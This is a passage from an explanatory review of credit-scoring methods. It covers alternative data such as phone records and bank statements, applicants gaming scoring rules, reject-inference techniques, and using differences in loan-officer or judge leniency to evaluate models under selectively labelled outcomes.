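From records of calls and texts made before the change, the researchers calculated about 5,500 indicators, such as whether a person's phone use followed a monthly cycle, whether it was growing, and how far the person traveled. For customers with a credit bureau record, models using bureau data had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, little better than guessing, while models using phone data had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76. The phone models did about as well for customers without a record, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.77.

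Björkegren and Grissen also calculated that if the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with a bureau record, the default rate would have been 9.7% if they were selected using bureau data and 8.3% using the most conservative phone model. Among customers without a record who met the same standard on the phone model, it would have been 6.6%.

The models with the highest AUCs did worse on later customers. Customers switched in different weeks, and some weeks had more defaults than others, so a model could score well partly by using the phone data to identify the week. When the researchers built versions that only compared customers who had switched in the same week, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.63. They also trained all the models on the earlier half of the customers and tested them on the later half. The standard phone models fell from 0.71 and 0.76 to 0.63 and 0.60,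 while the same-week versions scored 0.64 and 0.59. Models using bureau data scored between 0.55 and 0.58, so the phone data still had an advantage, but a much smaller one. Part of the drop may be due to the shorter phone histories used in this test.

The phone company included only customers who used their phones enough, and the researchers never obtained its exact selection rule or any data on the people it left out. Within the sample, the model worked about equally well for lighter and heavier users. The results may not carry over to cash loans, because people who don't pay a phone bill lose their service, which makes it an unusual debt. Grissen worked for Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a credit-scoring company that took part in the project.

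### Fintech underwriting and bank statements

Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, compared the decisions of a large US lending platform with those of a traditional model. Under the traditional model, the probability of rejection would have been 70% higher, and people with low credit scores would have paid higher interest rates. The platform's model includes education and employment, and the later journal version reports that the platform approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. The main beneficiaries are the "invisible primes" of the title, people who have thin files and low scores but are unlikely to default. The paper attributes their gains mainly to the additional data and less to the more sophisticated model, which fits what Blattner and Nelson found for mortgages.

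Any lender can approve more people by accepting more risk, so a higher approval rate alone does not show that a model predicts better. The relevant evidence is how the additional borrowers repay. Among people whom a traditional lender would have rejected, the platform has this evidence only for those it approved. It turned down the other 70% to 85%, so it has no outcomes for them. The findings therefore support using the extra data to pick out some good borrowers from this group, but leave open how well the model ranks the rest. A presentation by Di Maggio and colleagues lists Carmichael's affiliation as Upstart, a company that uses this kind of model in lending and has an interest in the result.

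Bank statements seem more directly relevant to repayment than a person's phone or email address, because they show money coming in and going out, and an applicant who has never borrowed can still have them. Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, tested them on 611 small businesses in Malaysia that had applied for loans, 93 of which had a history of default. The authors work at AI Lens, which developed the system. They turned six months of each business's statements into ten features, such as the growth of the average balance.

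They fitted the models on 366 of the businesses and tested them on the other 245. A logistic regression using only the application form had an AUC of 0.647. It reached 0.763 with only the bank statements and 0.806 with both. More complicated models did worse, at 0.680 or less, probably because they had so few defaults to learn from. The test set contained only 37 defaulters, so by a standard formula the AUC of 0.806 has a margin of error of about 0.09. The paper describes the 93 businesses as having "a history of default", which could mean they defaulted before or after the months the statements cover. If it was before, the model may partly be detecting the effects of a default rather than predicting one.

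Ng and colleagues also analyze rejected cases. A lender with a model like theirs might check its past decisions by scoring the applicants it rejected. Even if they score much worse than the approved ones, this doesn't prove that the lender was right to reject them. Suppose it rejected every business whose average balance had shrunk by 20%. Among the businesses it approved, the default rate was 5% for those whose balance grew by 20% and 15% for those whose balance stayed level. A logistic regression fitted only to these loans continues the trend and predicts that 37% of the rejected businesses would default.

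That prediction only extends a trend among approved businesses. The true default rate of the rejected ones might be 60%, or it might be 18%, perhaps because many had just bought stock for a busy season. Their scores would be equally bad either way. Blattner and Nelson had a better check, because they could see whether rejected applicants paid their other debts.

### Applicants who know what counts

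A good payment record is hard to fake, since the usual way to get one is to pay on time. Many of the substitutes are easier to change. Berg and colleagues divided the retailer's traces into those that cost money to change, such as owning an expensive device or paying for an email account, and those that don't, such as shopping in the afternoon or checking one's spelling. On their own, the costly traces had an AUC of 0.610 and the free ones 0.672. Berg and colleagues argue that many of the free ones reflect habits that are hard to keep up, and they found no sign that the traces had become less accurate by the end of 2016. But the retailer had been using the traces for little more than a year by then, and its customers may not have known.

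In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested what people do when they know how they are scored. Lending apps in Kenya already used phone data to decide who got a loan, and an estimated 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them for completing weekly challenges.

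Some challenges rewarded a single behavior, for example with 3 shillings for each text message, up to a limit of 250, to show how easily people could change it. For every additional cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts, whereas the same increase for weekend calls to people outside their contacts produced only about one more call. Some people also changed their behavior more easily than others, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th. These differences make predictions less accurate. If everyone sent 25 extra texts, their ranking would stay the same, but if some sent 50 and others none, the number of texts would be a weaker basis for telling people apart.

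Other challenges resembled a loan application. The app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if their phone use led it to classify them as, for example, high-income or intelligent. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. When participants knew the rule, standard models performed 23% worse on average.

The researchers also tested a method that accounts for such behavior in advance. Suppose a rule rewards each extra text with β, and the burden of sending m extra texts, in money and trouble, is (c/2)m². The net gain is βm − (c/2)m², which is greatest when m = β/c. A standard model uses a β that predicts well from x, the number of texts people send when nothing depends on it. The new method uses a β that predicts well from x + β/c, the number they will send once the rule is in force. It therefore puts less weight on behavior that people can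 change easily, especially if some find it much easier than others. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of this method by only about 8%.

The experiment shows that people respond to such rules, but it is a weak guide to how much a lender would lose. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income even before anyone had a reason to change how they used their phone, so the 23% loss is from a low starting point. Participants were also competing for small prizes, while someone who needs a loan may try harder and has longer to learn what works. By August 2026 the paper had been retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a more modest claim than "manipulation-proof".

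When applicants respond to a scoring rule by sending more texts, they cause concept shift, because the same number of texts no longer goes with the same chance of repayment. A test on past borrowers will miss this if their phone records date from before texts affected scores. But not every response makes a model worse. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, qualifying for larger loans was one of the five main reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. People who save for that reason may well become more likely to repay, unlike people who send extra texts.

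## What can be inferred about rejected applicants without lending to them?

When a lender turns someone down, it keeps the application form. In *reject inference*, the lender uses these forms to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, then uses the estimates in its model. In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), David Hand and William Henley concluded that the features of rejected applicants are no help unless the lender makes additional assumptions. Methods that claim to learn about these applicants without lending to them therefore depend on believable assumptions.

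### Filling in the missing outcomes

The obvious method is to fit a model to the approved applicants, use it to predict what the rejected ones would have done, and then refit it to everyone. Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, proved for linear regression that the refitted model is identical to the first one. The same is true of logistic regression. The fitting procedure chooses coefficients for which

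Σ (y − p(x)) × x = 0

for every feature x, where p(x) is the predicted probability of default and the sum runs over the approved applicants. Now add the rejected applicants, using p(x) in place of each missing y. Each of them adds (p(x) − p(x)) × x, which is zero, so the old coefficients still solve the equation. Repeating the cycle changes nothing either.

Some methods instead count each rejected applicant as a defaulter or a repayer, whichever is more likely. This does change the model, but for no good reason. If 100 rejected applicants each have a predicted risk of 37%, rounding counts them all as repayers and erases the 37 defaults the model predicted. In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) show that this biases a logistic regression. They also warn against testing a model on outcomes that were filled in rather than observed. The loan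 officer's model would predict a 10% default rate for the 200 people the officer rejected. If their outcomes were filled in from that prediction, the model would look perfectly calibrated on them, although half would have defaulted.

Henley's more general argument also covers cleverer methods. If outcomes are missing at random, the probability of everything in the lender's files is a product of three factors:

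P(features) × P(decisions given features) × P(repayment of approved applicants given features)

The coefficients that link features to default appear only in the last factor, which doesn't involve the rejected applicants.

An assumption about the first factor can change this. *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* (Feelders, 2003) gives an example in which half of applicants would repay and half would default. The repayers' scores follow a bell curve centered on 6 and the defaulters' scores one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The lender approves everyone above 3, so only 14% of approved applicants are defaulters, and their scores come from the upper tail of their curve. If the lender knows that both curves are bell-shaped, the cluster of rejected scores around 2 shows where the other defaulters are.

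Henley points out that such an assumption would let a lender estimate everyone's risk from the rejected applicants alone, without seeing any repayments. Most of the information would then come from the assumed shape of the curves, and he doubts that credit data follow that shape.

### When the approved applicants are enough

Logistic regression needs no assumption about how features are distributed, because it estimates the default rate directly for each combination of features. Kozodoi and colleagues note that it needs no correction if outcomes are missing at random. The formula must also have the right shape. A lender that has approved some applicants of every kind can check the shape against their loans, but one that rejects everyone below a strict cutoff can only extrapolate below it, as the small-business lender did.

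*Lean Models and Reject Inference* (Banasik and Crook, 2017) describes the dilemma that follows from Hand and Henley's argument. If one formula fits all applicants, the lender can estimate it without bias from the approved ones alone, though less precisely than from a full sample. If no single formula fits, the model is wrong and the lender should replace it instead of adjusting it. But a lender without outcomes for rejected applicants can hardly tell which case it is in, so it may use reject inference as a precaution.

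Henley had data from a large mail-order company that included outcomes for applicants it would normally have rejected. He grouped applicants into six bands by the time since their last county court judgment for debt. In the riskiest band, 23% of all applicants were good risks, compared with 45% of those the company would have accepted. In the safest band, the figures were 56% and 69%. The company also used other information to make its decisions, so a model trained on accepted applicants using only the judgments would have been far too optimistic about applicants in general.

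But both sets of figures ranked the six bands in the same order. The two sets differed by 14 to 22 percentage points, and Henley's test found no clear sign that the gap varied from band to band. A lender that approves a fixed share of applicants would choose the same people using either set, but one that prices loans by risk would charge too little.

### Giving more weight to unusual approvals

If a lender has approved at least a few applicants of every kind, it can let them stand in for similar people it rejected. Each approved applicant gets the weight

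w = 1 / P(A = 1 given x)

so someone from a group with a 10% approval rate counts as ten people. Credit scorers call this *augmentation*. In practice, they estimate the approval probabilities with a second model, or sort applicants into bands and divide the number of applicants in each band by the number approved.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, half of them from existing customers:

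| | Applicants | Approved | Weight | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 500 | 400 | 1.25 | 20 (5%) |
| New customers | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 (20%) |

The default rate among approved applicants is 30 in 450, or 6.7%. The weighted rate is (20 × 1.25 + 10 × 10) / 1,000, or 12.5%, which is correct for all applicants if outcomes are missing at random.

The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 450 loans, because it depends so heavily on 50 of them. One more default among the new customers would raise it by a full percentage point. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

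(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 178

The 450 weighted loans give roughly as much information as 178 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size equals the number of approved applicants only if all the weights are the same.

The effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of approved loans. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and approved 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The bank approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so about 250 loans had to represent 3,872 new applicants. One borrower had a weight of 307, and the effective sample size was 342. Excluding new customers raised it to about 1,950 but removed the applicants a lender most needs to learn about.

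Weighting approved applicants can't correct for a strict cutoff. If the lender always followed its scorecard, everyone it approved had an approval probability of 1 and gets a weight of 1, and no approved applicant represents the people below the cutoff. Banasik and Crook find it paradoxical that the method fails when the lender knows its own approval rule perfectly.

Weighting approved applicants to represent rejected ones doesn't help when outcomes are missing not at random, meaning that approval depends on default risk that the recorded features don't capture. Suppose a loan officer approves 200 of 400 applicants with identical recorded features. Of those approved, 20 default, but 30% of all 400 would have defaulted if everyone had received a loan. Each approved applicant gets a weight of 2, so the 20 defaults count as 40 out of 400, and the estimated default rate stays at 10%.

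Even when weighting is possible and outcomes are missing at random, a lender with the right formula has no bias to remove, so weighting only reduces precision. Weighting is most useful when the formula is slightly wrong, because it then improves the fit for applicants near the cutoff. It worsens the fit for safer applicants, but the lender would approve them anyway.

### Modeling the approval as well as the loan

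The economist James Heckman proposed a way to deal with selection on unrecorded information, which is to model the decision and the outcome together. His original model was for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, researchers use a version called the bivariate probit. It has two equations:

a* = α·x + ε, and the lender approves if a* is zero or more

d* = β·x + υ, and the borrower defaults if d* is zero or more

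Here α and β are lists of coefficients, ε covers everything else that affects approval, and υ covers everything else that affects default. The model assumes ε and υ follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. If the loan officer is good at spotting reliable people, applicants with a high ε tend to have a low υ, so ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, outcomes are missing at random. The fitting procedure estimates α, β and ρ together, and β then describes all applicants.

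A lender can estimate ρ without seeing how any rejected applicant repaid, but to do so reliably it needs a variable that affects approval but not repayment. Suppose the loan officer normally approves 200 of the 400 identical applicants, and 20 of them default. In another month, head office sets a higher lending target, so the officer approves 300 out of 400 similar people, and 70 default. The extra 100 loans led to 50 extra defaults, so the people the officer would normally have rejected are much riskier than those normally approved. Differences between loan officers can provide the same kind of evidence.

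The target must not be related to repayment in any other way. If the bank lends less in recessions, the comparison fails, because more borrowers lose their jobs then. Even with a good variable, the lender learns only about applicants whose approval depended on it. The officer rejected 100 of the 400 in both months, and for them the model relies on its bell curves.

Without such a variable, the model relies entirely on the assumed bell curves. Among approved applicants with features x, the average of υ is ρ × λ, where λ is the height of the standard bell curve at α·x divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point. As α·x rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, λ falls from 0.80 to 0.51 to 0.29, which is nearly a straight line. If the same features appear in both equations, the model can therefore hardly distinguish ρ × λ from the features' ordinary effect on default. Feelders warns that the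 results are highly sensitive to the assumption of normality, which the lender can't test.

He also lists three studies in which the correlation had the unexpected sign, meaning that approved applicants were more likely to default than rejected applicants with the same recorded features. This could be a real effect, perhaps because the best applicants took offers elsewhere, or it could result from a wrong assumption about the errors. In tests on real loans, the method improved predictions only marginally.

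According to Banasik and Crook, the method could work only if approval depended on something that affects default and that both equations leave out, such as a loan officer's impression. If the lender followed its old scorecard exactly, ε is zero for everyone and there is no correlation to correct for. If the lender omitted one of the old scorecard's features from the new model, the bivariate probit doesn't fix the resulting bias, and the lender should put the feature back where possible.

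### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable* helps predict repayment but has no effect on approval among people with the same recorded features and the same repayment outcome. The lender must know its value for every applicant, including those it rejected.

Suppose the lender obtains records of late phone bills for the officer's 400 applicants. The officer never saw these records. Of the 120 people who would default, 60% have a late phone bill, compared with 20% of the 280 who would repay:

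| | Would default | Would repay | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| With a late phone bill | 72 (60%) | 56 (20%) | 128 (32%) |
| Approved | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Approved, with a late phone bill | 12 (60%) | 36 (20%) | 48 (24%) |

The lender can't see how the first two rows divide into defaulters and repayers, but it can see the last two rows and the overall 32%. If late phone bills had no effect on approval among people with the same outcome, the 60% and 20% it sees among borrowers also hold for all applicants. With d as the share of all applicants who would default,

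0.60 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d) = 0.32

so d = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30. This is the true default rate, and the lender has found it without approving anyone else. The calculation does use the features of rejected applicants, and it is consistent with Hand and Henley's conclusion because it adds an assumption about how the officer decided.

The result also depends on how well the shadow variable predicts default. If 21% of defaulters and 20% of repayers had late phone bills, the lender would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.40. An error of one percentage point in the overall share with late bills would then change the estimated default rate by 100 percentage points.

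This is roughly what happened with the German bank. In a 2013 analysis of its data, Bücker and his colleagues used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable, because it was the feature with the least apparent effect on approval. They estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for someone who would repay than for someone with the same features who would default. In the 2026 paper, Bücker found that the variable barely predicted default. Its test statistic was 0.33, and the usual threshold for a strong enough variable is 10. A 95% range for the 939 estimate that allows for this weakness runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not claim that its coverage is exactly 95%.

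He then tested all 13 features on the bank's scorecard. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, with a statistic of 16.8, but it was also one of the three features most strongly related to approval. Four features had no detectable effect on approval, but none of them scored above 3.0 as a predictor of default. He also found no usable shadow variable in a larger data set of 1.8 million applications to the US platform LendingClub in 2014. There, the credit score explained about five times as much of the approval decision as of repayment.

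### Why a good scorecard leaves no shadow variable

Bücker proves that this was to be expected. Suppose the lender's scorecard gives each applicant a score f(x), and f is the best predictor of default among all the formulas the lender was willing to consider, such as all weighted sums of the features. Suppose also that features affect approval only through the score, and that a better score always means a better chance of approval. Then

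P(A = 1 given x, y) = g(f(x))

where g always rises as the score improves.

A feature can be a shadow variable only if this probability stays the same when the feature changes and everything else, including the outcome y, is held fixed. Since g gives different probabilities for different scores, the score must stay the same too, so the scorecard can't use the feature. But the scorecard was the best available formula, so it uses any feature that improves predictions within that set of formulas. Any such feature therefore affects approval and can't be a shadow variable.

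The proof assumes that anything else that affects approval is unrelated to both the features and repayment. Under that assumption, outcomes would be missing at random given all the features, and the lender would not need a shadow variable. But the same steps work if a loan officer's hunches are related to repayment, as long as those hunches are unrelated to the features among people with the same outcome. The equation then has one g for defaulters and another for repayers, and a feature that changes the score still changes the chance of approval.

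Bücker lists three places where a shadow variable might still exist:

- A feature may affect default in a way the scorecard's formula can't represent. In one of his simulations, default depended on the square of a feature and the scorecard could use only straight lines. The square then predicted default well and had almost no effect on approval. A scorecard that cuts each feature into bins can already capture such a curve, so an interaction between two features is a more likely candidate there.
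- The lender may now want to predict something else, such as default over five years instead of one.
- The old scorecard came from an earlier and already selected group of borrowers. A feature that was useless among them may be useful among today's applicants.

Manual overrides are not another exception, because they make approval depend on features in additional ways. A feature also doesn't become a better shadow variable just because the lender underuses it. In a second simulation, Bücker made part of a feature's effect invisible to the scorecard. The feature became a weaker predictor in the form the scorecard could use, but its effect on approval shrank by about the same proportion.

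### Worst-case bounds

Without these assumptions, a lender can still calculate a range for the default rate among all applicants. Suppose it approves 60% of applicants and 5% of those approved default. These defaulters are 0.60 × 5% = 3% of all applicants. The overall default rate is therefore between 3%, if none of the rejected 40% would have defaulted, and 43%, if all of them would have. The width of the range always equals the share of applicants rejected. More loans approved under the same policy make the 5% more precise but don't narrow the range.

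Assuming that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones raises the lower end to 5%. That may sound safe, but Feelders asks whether it begs the question, and it leaves the upper end at 43%. To lower that, the lender has to limit how much riskier the rejected applicants could be. One way is to choose a number Γ and assume that, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of default for rejected applicants are at most Γ times and at least 1/Γ times those for approved ones. If everyone in the example has the same features, the ranges are:

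| Assumption | Default rate if rejected | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 3–43% |
| Rejected applicants are no safer | 5–100% | 5–43% |
| Γ = 2 | 2.6–9.5% | 4.0–6.8% |
| Γ = 3 | 1.7–13.6% | 3.7–8.5% |
| Γ = 9 | 0.6–32.1% | 3.2–15.9% |

Assuming a value for Γ makes the ranges much narrower, but nothing in the lender's records shows which value is right. The loan officer's case requires a Γ of 9, because the odds of default were 1 to 9 among approved applicants and 1 to 1 among rejected ones. In Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data, the odds of default on other loans were about 5.4 times higher for rejected applicants than for approved ones, though recorded features explain part of that difference.

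Allowing for even a modest effect of unrecorded information on approval can leave little certain. Bücker looked at nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among the German bank's approved existing customers. He then allowed for the possibility that, among people with the same features, those who would repay had been up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as those who would default. Once he included sampling error, only the coefficient for the worst class of credit bureau score was sure to keep its sign. Three of the nine were no longer significant even when he assumed that outcomes were missing at random, because the estimates now covered all existing customers who had applied and the data contain less information about the rejected ones.

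### What "Hidden Tails" can certify

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses the same kind of limit to evaluate a model's worst errors. Each person's error is the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, so a model that gives a defaulter an 11% risk has an error of 0.89², or 0.79. The *tail risk* is the average over the worst 5% of errors. For a chosen Γ, Mansouri derives the exact range of tail risks compatible with the data, then widens it to allow for sampling error. The method certifies the model if the top of the widened range is below the lender's threshold. The certificate is valid only if Γ is large enough and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

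LendingClub's applicants don't meet the second condition. Of 390,644 applications from 2012, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, the platform's minimum, and none of them led to a loan. Mansouri therefore can't certify anything about the full group of applicants. To get estimates, he extended a model of default among borrowers to everyone else and used its predictions as the starting point for Γ. He describes the results as sensitivity estimates. They depend on that extrapolation and on imperfectly matched records. For example, a borrower's recorded loan amount may be what LendingClub approved, while a rejected applicant's is what the person requested.

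The estimates for three models were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Tail risk | Borrowers only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 | 0.682–0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 | 0.745–0.843 |
| Logistic regression, defaults counted twice | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 | 0.757–0.841 |

The model that counts defaults twice is clearly the best when judged on borrowers alone, but for all applicants it has the highest estimated tail risk when Γ is 1. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, has the lowest. It still has the lowest when Γ is 2, but when Γ is 3 its range overlaps with those of the other two models. A low tail risk doesn't make a model useful. Predicting 50% for everyone would give a tail risk of only 0.25, because no error could be larger than that.

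Mansouri also tested the method on 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes, so he could check the answers. In each of 20 trials, he hid about 55% of the outcomes, choosing them so that the correct Γ was 3. With Γ set to 3 and a rough allowance for sampling error, the ranges for each model contained the true tail risk in 19 or 20 of the trials. Even without that allowance, the ranges were often too wide to rank the models. The method ranked the two models correctly in 37 of 60 pairwise comparisons and left the other 23 undecided. When he set Γ to 1, which treats the outcomes as missing at random, he got an answer for every comparison, but 16 of the 120 answers across two definitions of the tail were wrong. The test covers only people who got loans, and Mansouri knew the right Γ because he had hidden the outcomes himself.

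In a further experiment, Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when he chose outcomes for how much they could narrow the range, compared with 16% when he chose them at random. He could reveal them because these borrowers had already repaid or defaulted. A rejected applicant has no outcome to look up unless someone else made the loan.

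## Can the decisions of other lenders or officers supply the missing outcomes?

When a strict loan officer rejects an applicant, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. But similar applicants who happened to reach a more lenient officer got loans, and the lender knows whether they repaid. A rejected applicant may also have borrowed from a different lender, whose reports to a credit bureau show whether they repaid that loan. Both sources record actual outcomes, which reject inference can only estimate, but using either requires some assumptions.

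### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns 200 applicants at random to two loan officers:

| Officer | Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict | 100 | 60 | 9 | 15% |

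The lender wants to know whether a model that also approved 60 applicants in 100 would choose better than the strict officer. It can't test the model on the strict officer's own cases, because the model would approve some people whom that officer rejected. Instead, it starts from the lenient officer's loans:

1. It takes the 90 people the lenient officer approved, all of whom have known outcomes.
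2. It ranks them by the model's predicted risk.
3. It removes the riskiest until only 60 remain. Suppose 12 of the 30 people it removes had defaulted.
4. It counts the defaults among the remaining 60. There are six, a rate of 10%.

The model's default rate is 10%, compared with 15% for the strict officer at the same approval rate. With only 100 applicants each, a difference of three defaults could easily be chance, so a reliable comparison needs many more cases. The strict officer's figure is an actual result, so it already reflects anything that officer noticed about applicants in person.

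Contraction's weak point is its assumption that the model would also reject the 10 people the lenient officer rejected. The lender can check this by scoring them, because it has their recorded features. Suppose four of them are among the 60 applicants the model ranks safest out of all 100. The model would then approve those four and only 56 of the 90 with known outcomes. If one of the four borrowers they replace defaulted, the model's loans include five known defaults and four unknown outcomes. Its default rate is then between 5 in 60 and 9 in 60, and at the upper end it does no better than the strict officer.

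The method therefore works best when the most lenient officer approves nearly everyone. It can't evaluate a model at an approval rate higher than that officer's. If that officer had approved only 65 of 100 applicants, the other 35 would have no outcomes, and the model might approve many of them.

### Bail judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to bail, using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. Starting with the people the most lenient group had released, they had an algorithm choose more people to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter group's. They could then compare crime under the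 algorithm's choices with crime under the stricter judges' decisions.

The paper's best-known figures come from a broader policy simulation, in which the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures depend on releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Nobody knows what those people would have done, so the researchers estimated it from released defendants with similar records. Contraction avoids this step because it only jails people whom judges had released. Its evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants well is therefore stronger than the simulation's evidence for the exact size of the gains.

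One objection to contraction is that judges know things that are not in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If lenient judges use this knowledge well, the people they release are safer than their records suggest, and an algorithm that starts from those releases benefits from the judges' screening. Contraction in effect tests a lenient judge and an algorithm working in sequence. A court that replaced its judges with the algorithm would lose the judges' screening, like the lender that replaced its loan officer with a model.

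Judges may also care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who jails a defendant with a low overall risk might be worried about violent crime in particular, or about treating racial groups unequally. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the goals they could measure. A lender comparing a model with its officers would also have to consider what else the officers care about, since an officer may knowingly approve a risky loan because its interest rate makes up for the risk.

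Later work on New York City judges makes it less likely that private knowledge explains all their apparent mistakes. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate is a minimum, so other judges may make such mistakes too.

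### Assignment and order

If the lender sends difficult applications to its most experienced officers, or if applicants choose their own branch, the two officers will see different kinds of applicants. The strict officer may then have a higher default rate because their applicants were riskier. The lender can compare the two pools only on the features it has recorded. Assigning applications at random prevents both kinds of sorting, and a lender that handles applications centrally could do this with little effort.

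Even with random assignment, estimating the default rate of the people on whom the officers disagree requires another assumption. The lenient officer approved 90 people, 30 more than the strict one, and had nine more defaults. If both officers rank applicants in the same order and differ only in how far down the ranking they approve, the strict officer would have approved 60 of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, and the other 30 have a default rate of 9/30, or 30%.

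Now suppose the officers look for different things, and the lenient officer would have rejected six of the people the strict officer approved. Then the strict officer would have turned down 36 of the lenient officer's borrowers, not 30. The default rate among those 36 could be as low as 25%, if none of the six defaulted, or as high as 42%, if all six did. The totals in the table are the same in every case.

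A single lender can also be stricter at some times than at others. Blattner and Nelson, for example, studied extra lending before regulatory examinations at 2,324 banks. They point out that the gap in default rates between borrowers who only just qualify and the average borrower shows how much a lender learns from its screening. If the lender learned nothing, both would default at the same rate. In the example, the strict officer's borrowers default at 15% and the next 30 people in line at 30%, so the officer's judgment does help identify safer borrowers.

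### An exact answer or a range

A lender usually wants to know the default rate among all applicants, including those whom even the lenient officer rejected. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when several decision-makers are enough to find it. They treat the assigned officer, Z, as an *instrumental variable*, which here means something that affects approval but has no connection with whether the applicant would repay. Under one further condition, the default rate for applicants with features x is

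P(y = 1 given x) = Cov(A × y, Z given x) / Cov(A, Z given x)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly two quantities vary together. With two officers, this is the difference in defaults per applicant divided by the difference in approval rates. Ignoring recorded features and treating the shares in the table as exact, it gives

(0.18 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.30

But 30% can't be the default rate of all applicants. Of the lenient officer's 100 applicants, 18 defaulted and 10 have unknown outcomes, so the rate is at most 28%. The formula gives the default rate of the applicants the officers disagree on, who are riskier than average.

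The further condition rules this out by requiring that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the officer's effect on the chance of approval be uncorrelated with the risk of default. This holds if the recorded features contain everything that helps predict default, or if moving from the strict officer to the lenient one raises everyone's chance of approval by the same number of percentage points, whatever the officers notice. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only when the condition holds, and they consider it too strong for many real cases. A lenient officer typically approves more of the doubtful applicants, while either officer would approve the obviously good ones.

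Without the condition, the lender can still calculate worst-case bounds from each officer's records. Because the applicants were assigned at random, the true rate must lie within both ranges:

| Officer | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18% | 28% |
| Strict | 9% | 49% |
| Both | 18% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions. Here, the strict officer's records don't narrow the range. They never do when both officers rank applicants in the same order, because the lenient officer then approves everyone the strict one would. The strict officer's loans can narrow the range only if they include people the lenient officer would have rejected, so the disagreement about order that spoiled the earlier calculation can help here.

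The lender could also extend the trend. Going from 60% to 90% approval added nine defaults per 100 applicants, so approving everyone would add three more, for a total default rate of 21%. This estimate is inside the range but probably too low, since the last 10 applicants are likely to be riskier than the 30 before them. If the most lenient officer had approved only 65%, the lender would have to extend the trend much further.

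Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated 10 loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden factor related to repayment. Models trained with the new methods classified borrowers more accurately than models trained only on the approved loans, and their advantage grew as the hidden factor became more important. Giving more weight to unusual approvals helped little, as expected when outcomes are missing not at random.

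The range-based method did better than the exact formula, even in the simulations that met the formula's condition. The researchers think this is because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. If the officers hardly differ in leniency, that quantity is close to zero, and a small error in it changes the answer a lot. The test conditions also favored both methods, because a real lender had already approved all the loans and the 10 invented officers all responded to the hidden factor in the same way. Real officers may notice different things.

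### Comparing models without knowing their exact error

A lender can tell which of two models is better without knowing exactly how well either performs, if the models disagree only about applicants whose outcomes are known. The unknown outcomes then affect both models equally.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies a related idea to fairness. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if any alternative that improves fairness or either group's accuracy makes another of these three worse. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are. For these measures, it gives a test of whether a lender's current yes-or-no rule could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the paper constructs a single alternative that is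 more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

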